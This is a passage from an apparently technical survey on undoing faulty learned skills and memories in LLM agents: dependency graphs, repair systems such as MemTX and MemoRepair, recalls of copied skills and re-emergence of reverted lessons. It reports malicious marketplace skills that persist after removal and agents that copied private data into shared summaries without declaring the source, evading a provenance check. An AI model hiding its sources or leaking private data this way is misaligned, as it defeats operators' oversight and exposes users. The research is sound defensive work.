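Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of residue that can remain in an agent. Content residue is text that is still readable, behavioral residue still affects the agent's decisions, and derivational residue lets someone reconstruct the removed information from a summary, skill or other derived product. Deleting the original record removes only the readable text stored there. Xu and colleagues describe an audit by Lei and colleagues, who planted made-up strings in the conversation histories of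 50 simulated users. After the auditors deleted only the raw records, the two models they tested still leaked strings through the summaries, with leakage scores of 0.20 and 0.22. Writing new summaries cut the scores to 0.11 and 0.10, and deleting or blanking out both the records and the summaries reduced them to zero.

The survey covered research up to August 25, 2026, and found only three studies that directly tested removal in language-model agents. None tested plans, tool outputs, shared memory and independent agents together. Only one study, on removing learned tool use, partly checked whether removal lasted, by measuring overall performance on the removed tools after successive rounds of deletion.

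Xu and colleagues consider it one of the main unsolved problems to find the affected material. A learned skill can reflect an experience without containing any readable record of it. Searching for matching words will miss such a skill, and searching for similar meaning may also select unrelated skills that the operator should keep.

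## Tracking what depends on what

The software running the agent could have recorded what the agent was reading when it wrote the credit skill. A *dependency graph* is a record that links each entry or output to whatever the agent made using it. An operator who finds a bad entry can follow the links to everything that may have inherited the fault.

### Three kinds of link

A *declared link* exists when one skill names another and calls it. For example, a skill for monthly reports might tell the agent to run the date skill first. *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic-simulation agent that can build complex skills out of simpler ones this way. Software can find declared links by reading the skill files. They are fairly easy to repair because the calling skill uses whatever version is installed. If the operator restores a sound earlier version of the date skill, the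 report skill uses it from then on. Removing the date skill stops the report skill from working, which someone will probably notice.

An *influence link* exists when the agent used one item to write another. Changing the old item does not correct the new one. Influence links usually leave no trace in the text, so the software has to record them when the agent writes the new item. SimSkill saves some of the information needed, since its record of each task includes the memory items the agent used.

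A *similarity link* connects entries with similar content, whatever their origin. Memory systems use these links for search. A note that American customers write the month first is similar to the date skill, but the note is correct and the agent may have learned it from a customer. The credit skill descends from the date skill but has almost nothing in common with it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, a survey by Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), similarly distinguishes provenance links, which lead back to the evidence, from associative links between related memories.

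Only declared and influence links should determine how far a rollback reaches. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, tested using similarity instead. A user told a chatbot ten facts about themselves and later asked it to forget one, and the system deleted every message above a certain similarity to that fact. With a cutoff of 0.2, the chatbot still answered 9% of questions about the forgotten facts, while its accuracy on the other facts fell from 100% to 86%. Deleting as thoroughly as a system with a dependency graph required a cutoff of 0.1, which reduced accuracy on the other facts to 25.8%. The test covered only 20 user profiles, but the problem is probably general because no cutoff can separate entries derived from the deleted one from independent entries on the same subject.

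### The date skill's graph

In the example, the graph has these links:

- from the date skill to each of the 60 payment dates
- from each payment date to any reminder the agent based on it
- from customer A's payment date to the entry "customer A pays late"
- from that entry to the credit skill
- from the credit skill to A's shorter credit terms
- from the date skill to the other team's copy, if anyone recorded the copying

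Let $F$ be the set of entries the operator reverts. The revert has to consider everything that someone can reach from $F$ by following declared and influence links, including $F$ itself:

$$C(F) = \text{Reach}(F)$$

With the date skill as $F$, the search finds two derived entries in the agent's own store. Outside the store, it finds 60 payment dates, all the reminders based on them (including the five mistaken ones), and A's credit terms. This graph may not include the copy, which belongs to another team.

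The search has to continue past the direct descendants. Ohrimenko gives the example of a chatbot that could see only the last five messages of a conversation. In the first message, the user mentioned living in Paris, and the chatbot drew on this in its second reply. By the fourth reply, the first message was out of view, but the chatbot could still see its second reply, and through it that answer also depended on the user's location.

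The graph shows everything the agent made with the skill, including the dates it read correctly. Once the operator has identified the roughly 22 wrong dates, they can run a second search from those. This search finds the mistaken reminders, "customer A pays late", the credit skill and the credit terms, and leaves out reminders based only on correct dates. The operator still has to check any entry the agent wrote directly from the date skill, because that entry could repeat the month-first rule without using a wrong date.

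The operator then has to treat each item according to what it is. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, automate this sorting for agents that share a memory. When someone retracts a record, MemTX follows the links from it and does one of three things:

- It revokes facts that an agent derived from the record.
- It withdraws summaries, profiles, search-index entries and shared copies until someone can rebuild them from the remaining sources.
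- It logs actions such as refunds, either as needing compensation or, if the action is irreversible, as an effect that has escaped.

MemTX only logs that compensation is due, and something else has to carry it out. It also treats each tool as always reversible or always irreversible, although some actions, such as refunds, become harder to undo over time.

To check that the repair misses no descendants, the researchers had a program work through every state that MemTX could reach in ten steps with up to four records and three simultaneous transactions. It found no violations in 5,530,160 states. The program covered only two of the six record types, but 10,000 random sequences covering all six also produced no violations. Earlier checking had exposed a case in which MemTX missed some descendants. The configurations tested were small. The program also looked for descendants by following the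 recorded links, so it could not detect a link nobody had recorded.

In tests with 90 invented cases, not following the links lowered the success rate by about 11 percentage points on both models tested. Treating every type of record alike did not reduce task success, but it lost the log of actions that need compensation, which an operator needs after a rollback.

### Entries with more than one source

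Suppose that in January customer A really did pay an invoice late, and the agent could see this when it wrote "customer A pays late". The entry then has a false source and a true one. Whether the revert should remove it depends on how the agent used the two sources.

AI researchers worked on this problem in the 1970s. A *truth maintenance system*, such as the one Doyle published in 1979, records the reasons for each conclusion and uses them to trace the consequences of a change. Each reason, called a justification, has a list $I$ of statements that have to be accepted and a list $O$ of statements that must not be. The system accepts a conclusion $v$ if at least one of its justifications is valid:

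$$v \text{ is in} \iff \text{for some justification } (I, O) \text{ of } v, \text{ all of } I \text{ is in and all of } O \text{ is out}$$

A statement is "in" if the system currently accepts it and "out" otherwise. The list $O$ can hold exceptions. For example, a late payment might count against A unless A had disputed the invoice.

There are two ways to record the January payment. If it was enough by itself to justify the entry, the entry has two justifications and stays when the misread date is removed. If the agent concluded from two late payments that A had a habit of paying late, the entry has a single justification with both payments in $I$, so removing either payment removes the entry.

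The second version fits better here, because one late payment is weak evidence of a habit. The operator could replace the entry with "customer A paid one invoice late in January", which the remaining source fully supports. A plain list of sources would not show whether the agent needed both payments or only one.

When a statement changes, a truth maintenance system reconsiders everything that rests on it. According to the lecture slide *Truth-Maintenance Procedure*, it looks for a valid and well-founded justification for each affected conclusion and marks the conclusion "out" if it finds none. "Well-founded" means that the chain of reasons does not lead back to the conclusion itself. For example, customer A's next ordinary payment may count as late only because of the shorter terms, which came from the entry itself. After the revert, that payment could be the only support left for the entry,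 and the system would reject this support as circular.

Truth maintenance systems received their justifications from a program that reasoned in explicit steps. A language model doesn't produce such a record. It can list its reasons if the developer asks, but the list may not match what influenced the text, and it may not show which sources would have been enough to support it.

*Reference counting* is a simpler method. In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang and colleagues keep a counter for each shared item in the agent's memory. Deleting a source lowers the item's counter by one, and the system removes the item when the counter reaches zero. The system marks the agent's reflections as outdated instead of counting their sources. If "customer A pays late" had a counter, deleting one of its two sources would lower the counter to one, and the entry would stay unchanged. The count doesn't show whether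 the remaining source is sufficient, or whether that source depends on the entry itself.

The paper is inconsistent about which items should survive. Its formal definition removes every item derived directly or indirectly from the deleted record, even if the item has other support, while its procedure keeps items with remaining sources. Under the definition, the operator would lose the entry about A even if A had paid late ten times.

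When the researchers deleted records from the agent's memory, the memory's accuracy on the forgotten exam questions fell from 78% to 14% on one benchmark, from 84% to 30% on a second and from 68% to 26% on a third. Accuracy changed by at most two percentage points on the questions it was supposed to keep. These results don't show how much the counting helped, because the researchers did not compare it with deleting all the derived items.

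### How MemoRepair repairs a lineage

MemoRepair is the system that Zhao and colleagues used to repair stored entries and weights together. It starts with a bad entry and repairs the lineage, meaning that entry and everything derived from it, in four steps:

1. *Withdraw.* It takes the whole lineage out of service before repairing anything. Skipping this step roughly halves the repair time, but the agent can then use the bad entries until the repair is finished.
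2. *Look for remaining support.* It checks what it can rebuild from sources outside the lineage, along with a corrected version of the bad entry if the operator has one. It can recompute a stored tool result, rewrite a summary or a skill, and retrain weights. Some entries have no usable sources left and stay withdrawn.
3. *Choose the repairs.* Rebuilding takes computing time, and some repairs require others first. MemoRepair selects the set with the greatest value after costs.
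4. *Test and republish.* It carries out the repairs in order and returns an entry to service only if the new version passes its tests and the affected entries it was rebuilt from have passed theirs.

For the third step, let $w_i$ be the value of repair $i$ and $c_i$ its cost, and let $x_i$ be 1 if the system selects the repair and 0 if it doesn't. The setting $\lambda$ determines how heavily costs count. MemoRepair solves

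$$\max_x \sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i \quad \text{with } x_i \le x_j \text{ whenever repair } i \text{ requires repair } j$$

The condition means that the system cannot select a repair without also selecting its prerequisites.

Suppose there are four possible repairs. Rebuilding the credit skill has a net value of 5, but it requires rebuilding a payment summary, which has a net value of −2 because it takes more work than the summary is worth by itself. Rebuilding a reminder template has a net value of 3, but it requires rebuilding a customer history, which has a net value of −4. The first pair gains 3 and the second loses 1, so only the first is worth doing. With $n$ possible repairs there are up to $2^n$ selections, so checking each one soon becomes impractical as $n$ grows.

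MemoRepair instead treats the choice as a *minimum cut* problem, which can be pictured as a network of pipes. Pipes run from a tap to each repair with a positive net value, and from each repair with a negative net value to a drain. Each of these pipes has a capacity equal to the size of its repair's net value. Pipes of unlimited capacity run from each repair to its prerequisites. The task is to stop all flow from the tap to the drain by cutting pipes with the smallest total capacity.

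Cutting a pipe at the tap means giving up that repair, and cutting one at the drain means accepting the loss from carrying out that prerequisite. Cutting an unlimited pipe would make the cut's total infinite, so the minimum cut never separates a selected repair from its prerequisites. In the example, the minimum cut goes through the reminder template's pipe (3) and the payment summary's pipe (2), for a total of 5. The positive values add up to 8, and subtracting 5 leaves 3, the gain from rebuilding the summary and the credit skill. Standard algorithms find a minimum cut efficiently even in large networks.

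The researchers tested MemoRepair on ToolBench, a collection of recorded tool use, and MemoryArena, which contains long tasks with stored preferences and past events. They simulated deletions, corrections and migrations (changes to a tool's interface that make old entries wrong). The table shows how many affected entries with an assigned repair method returned to service, and the cost relative to attempting every possible repair.

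| Benchmark | Event | Rebuilt by MemoRepair | Rebuilt by attempting every repair | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | Deletion | 22.4% | 24.6% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench | Correction | 45.1% | 48.8% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench | Migration | 36.5% | 38.7% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena | Deletion | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena | Correction | 33.1% | 35.6% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena | Migration | 17.0% | 18.4% | 0.64 |

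MemoRepair recovered over 90% of what was recoverable with 57% to 76% of the resources. A simpler rule, which ranked repairs by their value relative to the resources they needed, rebuilt fewer entries than MemoRepair in all six tests. In the ToolBench deletions, it rebuilt 20.3% and used more resources (0.72).

But most of the entries could not be recovered. After a deletion on MemoryArena, even attempting every repair restored only 5.5%, because stored records and answers usually required the deleted source as input. These percentages exclude entries the system had no method to repair, so the share of all affected entries restored may be lower. An operator who deletes a bad entry should expect to lose most of the entries derived from it, including the sound ones.

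Corrections did much better because they supplied a replacement source. Before repairing the rest, the operator in the example should write a date skill that reads the day first. The agent can then reread the 60 notices and use the corrected dates to work out which customers were really late.

With complete records of influence links, MemoRepair left none of the affected entries in service, as its design guarantees. Six memory systems without this kind of repair, including mem0 and Zep, left 69.8% to 94.3% of them in service, and 92.4% to 99.7% of their agents' later actions used withdrawn information.

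The researchers also report a task score, which they calculate from the affected entries a task uses. Each entry with no tested replacement adds a penalty of 1, plus another 0.5 if the old version is still in service. Removing everything therefore always scores better than doing nothing, whatever the agent achieves, so the score doesn't show whether rebuilding entries helps an agent complete its tasks.

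### What missing links cost

MemoRepair can withdraw only what the graph lists. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of gaps by removing influence links at four rates. With 1% of the links missing, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in service.

The reason is probably that one missing link hides everything beyond it. If the only route from the bad entry to a descendant has $k$ links, and each is missing with probability $p$, the search misses the descendant with probability

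$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

The next table compares this formula with the four measurements. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, and the researchers did not measure chain length.

| Links missing | Affected entries still in service | Chain length that fits | Prediction for 19 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 17.9 | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 19.4 | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 20.7 | 31.9% |
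| 5% | 61.8% | 18.8 | 62.3% |

A chain of about 19 links fits all four results fairly well. It also explains why the damage grows more slowly at higher rates. If the damage were proportional to the number of missing links, losing 5% of the links would leave 88.5% of the entries in service. The real graphs need not contain chains of exactly this length, because some entries are closer to the source than others and some can be reached by several routes.

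The search is less likely to miss items at the end of short chains. A's credit terms are four links from the date skill, so if 1% of links were missing at random, the search would miss the terms about 3.9% of the time.

Real gaps are unlikely to be random, though. If the company's software logs which skills the agent loads but not which payment records it reads, the graph has no link from A's misread date to "customer A pays late". Every search then stops at the payment dates, and the operator never finds the credit skill. Nguyen and colleagues consider it an open question how reliably memory systems pass on the effects of removing a source.

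Gaps also occur when a system relies on the agent to name its sources, as MemTX does. Li and colleagues built a harder set of 56 cases, including a group in which an agent copies private information into a summary that others can read and then acts on it. MemTX blocks the summary if the agent declares the private record as a source. In the tests, however, agents rewrote the private content without declaring its source, so MemTX had no link to check. MemTX and the eight other methods failed every case in this group with all five models. Most groups in the set have only four cases, but this failure isn't due to chance, because no check of declared sources can find a source the agent left out.

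The same omission would make a rollback fail. If the agent writes "customer A pays late" without naming the payment record, the repair will miss the entry, even though MemTX's link-following rules passed every check. A more capable model may not solve this, since GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, also left out the source.

### When everything counts as a source

The software around the model can record dependencies without the agent's help, because it assembles the text that the model reads. The simplest rule is to count everything in the context as a source of whatever the model writes next. This catches every influence that comes through the context, but it also records many sources that had no effect.

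In the contamination experiment by Shang and colleagues, this rule gives every skill from round 1 the same 144 descendants, which is 80% of the final library of 179 skills. In rounds 2 to 5 alone, the rule would record about 12,800 links, but the operator still couldn't use the graph to find the descendants that had inherited a particular fault.

One remedy is to put less in the context. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, starts a new session for each question and gives the model at most five stored messages, chosen by their similarity to the question. It records a link from each of these messages, and from the question itself, to the model's reply. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes every reply that the links connect it to, directly or through other messages. Ordinary chatbots usually include the latest exchange in the context, so each reply depends on the one before. Under DeLLM's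 deletion rule, deleting one message would then delete all the later replies.

A smaller context can leave out something the model needs. On questions about five-session conversations, DeLLM was right 79% of the time with one model and 69% with another, while the same models scored 84% and 76% with the full conversation. On a larger collection of facts about fictional authors, DeLLM did better than the full history with both models (89% against 68%, and 84% against 82%), probably because the models had less irrelevant text to search through.

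After users deleted one of their ten personal facts, DeLLM answered questions about that fact correctly 2.5% of the time, close to the 1% to 1.7% for a model with no memory. When users instead asked a chatbot with a full history to forget the fact, it still answered correctly at least 96% of the time.

Deleting one fact also left DeLLM's accuracy on the others at 100%, but this is weak evidence of how much an agent would lose. DeLLM records sources only for the model's replies, so facts that users had typed in could not count as descendants of the deleted one. An agent writes its own skills, so they do have sources. Under the same rule, deleting one skill can also delete dozens of useful skills that the agent wrote while the deleted one was in its context.

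Ohrimenko suggests several ways to delete less, such as removing only direct descendants or only those that the source strongly influenced. The first would miss the credit skill, which is an indirect descendant of the date skill. The second requires a reliable way to measure influence. She also suggests showing the user the full list, with the reason for each item, before deleting anything.

An operator with a long list can withdraw every entry, test each one, and put back those that pass, but this can take many runs. Checking 144 skills with the reserved-task test that Shang and colleagues used for new skills would take about 6,100 runs, even if all the tests shared one set of comparison runs.

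With the SKILL.md format, the list of sources is shorter because the software can leave out skill files the agent didn't open. The names and descriptions of those files stay in context, so the list misses any influence they have, but they are short and probably pass on few faults. In the example, the list would also have to include payment records, since the agent wrote "customer A pays late" from one of them.

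## Copies held by other agents

After the operator removes the date skill on day 10, the other team's agent keeps misreading dates because it still has a reworded copy of the skill. A revert's effect on a copy depends on who controls the copy and whether software synchronizes it with the original.

| Where the skill is | What a revert at the origin does | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
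| One store that several agents read | Removes the skill for all of them at their next read | An end to sessions that have already loaded it |
| Synchronized replicas (copies that software keeps identical) | Reaches each replica when it next synchronizes | A way to stop disconnected replicas from using the old version or sending it back |
| Independent copies, such as downloads, forks and backups | Nothing | The holders' names and their cooperation |
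| Reworded copies | Nothing | The same, plus a test that detects the fault in different words |

In all four cases, each agent's outputs and derived entries stay as they are.

### Shared stores and replicas

A shared store is the easiest case because it has only one file to remove or, with soft revocation, to mark. But lessons the agents wrote themselves can still circulate. In *EVOMAL* (2026), researchers withdrew a harmful skill after the first round, and the agents' own versions of it kept spreading with one model but died out with another.

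Replicas let agents keep working when a connection fails. Suppose a replica is offline on day 10, when the date skill is removed from the main store. The replica keeps supplying the skill, and when it reconnects, the software finds a file that exists in the replica but not in the main store. This could mean that the file was deleted from the main store or added to the replica. If the software treats it as an addition, it copies the date skill back to the main store. The usual remedy is to keep a small record of each deletion, called a tombstone, until every replica has received it.

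Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair with a replica that lost its connection and later rejoined. Afterwards, none of the affected entries was in service, and the repair took 1.12 times as long as usual. Overlapping repairs also left none in service but took 1.86 times as long as usual. The paper doesn't describe how long the replica was offline or whether agents used it during that time. MemoRepair's guarantee starts when a store acknowledges the withdrawal, which a disconnected replica can't do, so the result probably doesn't cover the time offline. A replica could stop supplying skills after a certain time without contact, but its agents would then have to work without them.

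### Agents that return with old memories

An agent that leaves a shared task and comes back has a similar problem, because its memory is an old copy of the team's. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with teams of five agents. One agent left, the other four changed the shared plans, and the first agent returned with its old notes.

TRACE compares the notes with a log of the changes since the agent left. It first drops notes that someone explicitly replaced or revoked. A language model then looks for changes that undermine a note without mentioning it, such as a new destination that makes a saved train recommendation useless. TRACE restores a private note based on a shared record only if that record is still valid.

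The table shows results with three models on a benchmark about conflicting information within a team.

| What the agent returns with | Valid information available | Outdated information rejected | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All its old notes | 50% | 50% | 93.5–98.4% |
| An empty memory | 0% | 100% | 96.4–97.8% |
| Notes selected by TRACE | 92.6–98.3% | 98.4–99.5% | 92.6–98.3% |

TRACE was much better at separating valid notes from outdated ones, but this made little difference to the answers. An agent with an empty memory answered about as well.

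The benefit was clearer on a benchmark where changes undermined old notes without mentioning them. TRACE answered 52% to 89% of its questions correctly, depending on the model, 18.5 to 27.5 points more than the best of the five other methods, but it processed about 2.3 times as much text. In a smaller test, a system that updates its notes as each change arrives did better than TRACE (81% against 59%) but processed about four times as much text. When the log stated replacements outright, TRACE did not consistently help. An operator can therefore help returning agents by explicitly logging a revert and the derived entries it affects, so that models don't have to infer them.

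### Reverts and recalls

A revert changes only the store that the operator controls, so removing copies held by other agents requires a *recall*, which gets the holders to remove or disable them. The operator needs a list of the holders, a way to reach them, and either their consent or a previously agreed right to disable the copies. Shortfalls in these requirements compound. If the operator knows 80% of the holders and can reach 90% of those, and 75% of the ones reached remove the skill, the recall eliminates 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 54% of the copies.

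It is hard to list everyone who holds a copy because people copy from copies. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) reconstructed how skills spread on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. One skill for web design reached 972 repositories (project folders) over 12 generations of copying. If each holder had a 90% chance of passing on a recall notice, someone 12 generations away would have a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of receiving it.

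Even the full history of public files doesn't give a reliable list of copies. An installation program had recorded the source of 1,534 skill folders, but Seddik's method identified that source in only 26.7% of cases, because it tends to select large catalogs that held the same skill.

Holders rarely record a copy's origin either. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) found that only 4.3% of copied files documented a traceable origin and 2.0% documented a version. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, examined 188 skills that developers had adapted from a public registry. In 33, the developers had changed details about provenance and distribution, for example by removing the license or the author's name.

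Copies of a skill are hard to identify by name. According to *Agent Skills* (2026), 46.3% of the listings in one marketplace collection share a name with at least one other listing. *SkillCenter* (2026) gives an example of a marketplace listing the same skill twice, with identical text but different names.

### What happens to copies after a change or removal

For *GitSkills* (2026), Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues collected 3.8 million skill files from public GitHub repositories in July 2026, and 50.5% were exact copies of another file in the collection. The collection does not include files in private repositories or on users' own computers.

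Most copies of a skill don't change when the original is edited. In Seddik's data, only 20.9% were updated to match. When a group of identical copies changed, all of them moved to the same new version in 11.1% of cases. The odds of this were 3.3 times as high if the copies had a single owner. Gao and colleagues found 1,295 copied skills that developers had never edited, and 40.2% of these were out of date because the original had since changed.

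These studies measured how edits spread, and many edits are improvements that agents with a copy can safely ignore. A removal may spread even less, because it gives those agents no new version to install.

The team behind ClawHub, a marketplace for skills, also keeps an archive of the skills on GitHub. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* reports that in February 2026 the archive still contained skills the team had removed from the marketplace for being malicious, and that many people were copying the archive for their own use. That month ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed 294 forks of the archive (copies under other GitHub accounts). One copy, *haosdent/skills*, includes a warning that the archive keeps suspicious skills for a short time for analysis. Deleting those skills from the archive later would not remove them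 from forks that had already copied them.

A removed skill can also come back under another name. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious skill that ClawHub removed on February 3, 2026, while a renamed variant with nearly 100 installations remained available. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reported 157 malicious skills, and the registries removed all of them. That figure covers only listings, and nobody counted the installed copies that remained.

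The marketplace determines where a skill has to be removed. According to *Context Matters* (2026), Skills.sh downloads skills from GitHub, so new installations should stop when an author deletes the skill from GitHub. ClawHub distributes skills itself, so someone has to remove the skill from ClawHub too.

The operator's own backups are also independent copies, so restoring one from day 5 brings the date skill back. The operator can keep a list of reverted skills outside the backups and remove those skills again after every restore.

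### Finding reworded copies

*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) found 46 patterns in 1,126 cases of developers adapting skills. An exact search for the original skill misses all of these adapted copies.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, used a program to score the similarity of 137,470 skills from a public registry, based on their descriptions, instructions and code. Exact matching marked 14.6% of the skills as duplicates, but the program found at least one close relative for 66.8%. In 95.3% of the related pairs, the two skills had different authors. One skill for testing computer security had 22 relatives, and removing only that skill from the registry would leave eight relatives that contained the same kind of risky code.

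The program can miss heavily reworded copies. In a test with 150 related and 150 unrelated pairs, it found every exact or partly edited copy, but only 46 of the 57 copies with more extensive changes. It also marked 7 of the unrelated pairs (4.7%) as copies. At that rate, it would wrongly mark about 47 skills in a company with 1,000 unrelated ones. The real number would probably be lower, because two thirds of the unrelated pairs in the test were on similar subjects.

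Similarity between two skills doesn't show which came first or whether both have the same fault. Of the 16,587 links that Zhu and colleagues found from skills with risky code, only 16% led to a skill with the same risky pattern. The operator can use similarity to shortlist skills, then test each one for the fault.

### Why the origin's graph misses the other team's work

Suppose the other team forecasts when money will arrive. By day 10, its agent has used the reworded date skill on 40 notices from the same customers and misread about 14 of them (40 × 132/365). It has also saved the memory entry "customer B pays in the first week of the month". The team has postponed a payment to a supplier because the forecast showed too little cash.

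The first team's dependency graph contains none of this, even if the team recorded everything its own agent did, because the other team's agent wrote to its own library. At most, the first team's log contains a record that someone read the skill on day 4.

Let $G_1$ be the first team's graph, $G_2$ the other team's, and $L$ the set of links between them. A search for everything that came from the reverted entries $F$ would have to cover all three:

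$$\text{Reach}(F;\, G_1 \cup G_2 \cup L)$$

If nobody recorded the copying, nothing links the two teams' records. A search that starts in the original team's records then finds only what those records contain, however complete the other team's are. The other team could have prevented this by saving the original's owner, name and version with its copy.

The first team also can't correct the other team's forecasts, so it has to send the other team what it needs to make the repair. The message should explain the fault, give the test (03/04 should produce 3 April), state when the original was in use, and include a corrected skill. A name or file fingerprint wouldn't be enough to identify the copy, because neither may match if the skill has been reworded. Once the other team has found its copy, it can search its own graph from there, correct the forecast, check the entry about customer B, and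 decide what to tell the supplier.

### Withdrawn packages and revoked certificates

On PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, a maintainer can *yank* a faulty release. Installers then skip it unless a project specifies that exact version. Anyone who has already installed the release keeps it. Cargo, the package manager for the Rust language, also lets existing projects keep downloading a yanked version if their lock file (a list of the exact versions in use) includes it.

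Deleting a package outright can break projects that depend on it. In 2016 many projects stopped building after a developer removed a tiny package called left-pad from npm, the registry for JavaScript. Deleting the source also may not stop new downloads. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found malicious packages for the Go language that Go's download server still supplied after the originals had disappeared from GitHub.

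Revoking a website's certificate works only if the user's software checks for the revocation. The certificate is a signed file that helps a browser confirm it has reached the right site. If the site's secret key leaks, the authority that issued the certificate can't delete existing copies, so it publishes a signed list of revoked serial numbers or answers queries about individual certificates. Browsers have often accepted a certificate when the check got no answer, because refusing it would have made working sites unreachable. Certificates also expire, which limits how long a revoked one can be used where browsers don't check. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, offers some that last about six days.

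An agent's software could check a revocation list before loading a skill, and stop using any copy that its holder hasn't renewed recently. If it checks hourly, the agent could still load a revoked skill for up to an hour after the revocation.

A revocation list would work less well for skills than for certificates. Changing a single character of a certificate invalidates its signature, so every working copy has the serial number on the list. A skill still works after rewording, and the new version isn't on any list. Skills are also harder to trace than packages, because a project's lock file lists the packages it uses, while a copied skill folder usually comes with no such record.

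Seddik recommends that platforms distribute references to specific versions of a skill instead of copies. The platform would then know which version each agent uses and could warn the agent's owner. If agents automatically followed the latest version, both reverts and bad updates would reach all of them.

### Remote disabling

An operator with the right to disable copies remotely wouldn't have to wait for the other team to read a message. This matters most when a skill steals passwords or makes payments, or when an agent runs unattended overnight. Disabling copies quickly also limits further copying. Seddik found that a new skill reaches few of its eventual adopters in the first week.

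The same right gives the origin power over other people's agents. A company could use it to pressure a customer, and an attacker who took over the origin's account could stop every agent that depends on the skill. Mistakes would spread just as fast. For example, Firefox disables add-ons that lack a valid signature from Mozilla, to protect users from harmful ones. In May 2019 one of Mozilla's certificates expired, and add-ons stopped working for most Firefox users until Mozilla sent out a fix.

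Disabling a skill can also disrupt work that was being done correctly. If the date skill disappears halfway through a batch of notices, the other team's agent may stop, or continue and guess the date format. The team the skill came from may also be wrong to think the copy is faulty. If the other team's customers were American, reading the month first would be correct.

Disabling a skill does not undo what it has set up. Unit 42, a security research group, described malicious skills that created scheduled jobs, which kept a connection to the attacker open after the skills were removed.

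A reasonable compromise is for holders to decide in advance what a recall may do. The other team's software could subscribe to recall notices, suspend any skill reported as malicious, and ask a person about skills reported as faulty. Recalls would then be fast where delay is most dangerous, and the team would stay in control because it could override either decision. This would work only for copies that the software can match to a notice. The software would probably not recognize the reworded date skill, so the operator would still have to contact the other team.

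## Whether the reverted lesson returns, and how recovery is measured

Suppose the operator has removed the date skill and the entries derived from it, and the other team has removed its copy. The agent keeps learning as it works, so it can write the same lesson again if whatever led to it the first time is still there, which is called *re-emergence*. The lesson returns as a new entry, often in different words, so a search for the old file won't find it.

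### How the lesson comes back

In the example, the payment history still gives 4 March as the date of customer A's payment. When A pays on 3 April, as announced, the history shows the payment as 30 days late, so the evidence against A is stronger after the revert than before. When the agent next reviews the account, even without the date skill or the old entry, it could easily write "customer A pays late" again and then a new credit skill.

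The date skill can return too. The transcripts from the first ten days show the agent handling 60 notices with the month-first rule, and most of them contain no sign of a mistake. If a job like Anthropic's Dreams distills these transcripts, the model may pick out the rule as a method that worked. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in attacks on agents' memories, where the agent takes a harmful action, nothing penalizes it, and the agent stores the run as a success. The skill may also return without the old transcripts. If the model tends to read 03/04 as 4 March, it can write the skill again from new notices.

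A check on the day of the revert can't rule this out. Suppose each nightly review has a probability $r$ of writing the lesson again, independently of the other nights. The probability that it is still gone after $n$ nights is

$$(1-r)^n$$

If the nightly probability of return is $r$ = 5%, the chance of seeing no return in 30 nights is about 21%. Ten nights without a return are also weak evidence that the lesson won't come back, since they are compatible with a nightly probability of up to 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

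The operator can lower $r$ by correcting the payment dates before the next review and excluding the runs that used the date skill from any distilling. Even then, someone should check what the agent learns. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gave agents only useful records, such as tasks they had already solved or tasks with correct solutions attached. The memories the agents distilled from these records still became less useful as distilling continued, while the raw records stayed useful.

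### What to keep from a failure

If the operator erases everything connected with the failure, including the transcripts and the complaint, the agent will have no old records to relearn the error from, but it will also have no warning against repeating it.

Old records can also help an agent correct itself. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its notes but never its recorded history. In one case, to correct an earlier interpretation, the agent needed visual details from the history that a text description alone would have lost. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), an agent doing simulated household tasks revised its accounts of earlier failures after later searches succeeded.

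Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, try a middle course by restoring an earlier state and adding notes on what went wrong. Their system saves the conversation and the workspace files together each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier snapshot and writes a note about the failed attempt, such as which ideas proved wrong and what to try next. If $c_k$ is the conversation at snapshot $k$, $s_k$ the files and $M$ all the notes so far, the agent continues from

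$$(\text{Inject}(c_k, M),\; s_k)$$

where "Inject" means adding the notes to the restored conversation.

The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed. A run ended in failure after five submissions in a row had failed the same one. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

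| What the agent continues from | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The current state, with no rollback | 62.2% |
| Earlier files and conversation, with notes | 87.8% |
| Earlier files and conversation, without notes | 51.2% |
| Earlier files, but the whole failed conversation | 65.9% |
| Earlier conversation, but the current files | 43.9% |

Going back without notes did worse than not going back. That gap is only nine tasks and could be chance, but the 37-point gap between having notes and not having them is too large to be chance. Keeping the whole failed conversation also did much worse than keeping a short note about it. A failed history probably hurts some models more than others. In *Recovery-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, GPT-5 did comparatively poorly on command-line tasks from a clean start but much better when it took over from a failed run.

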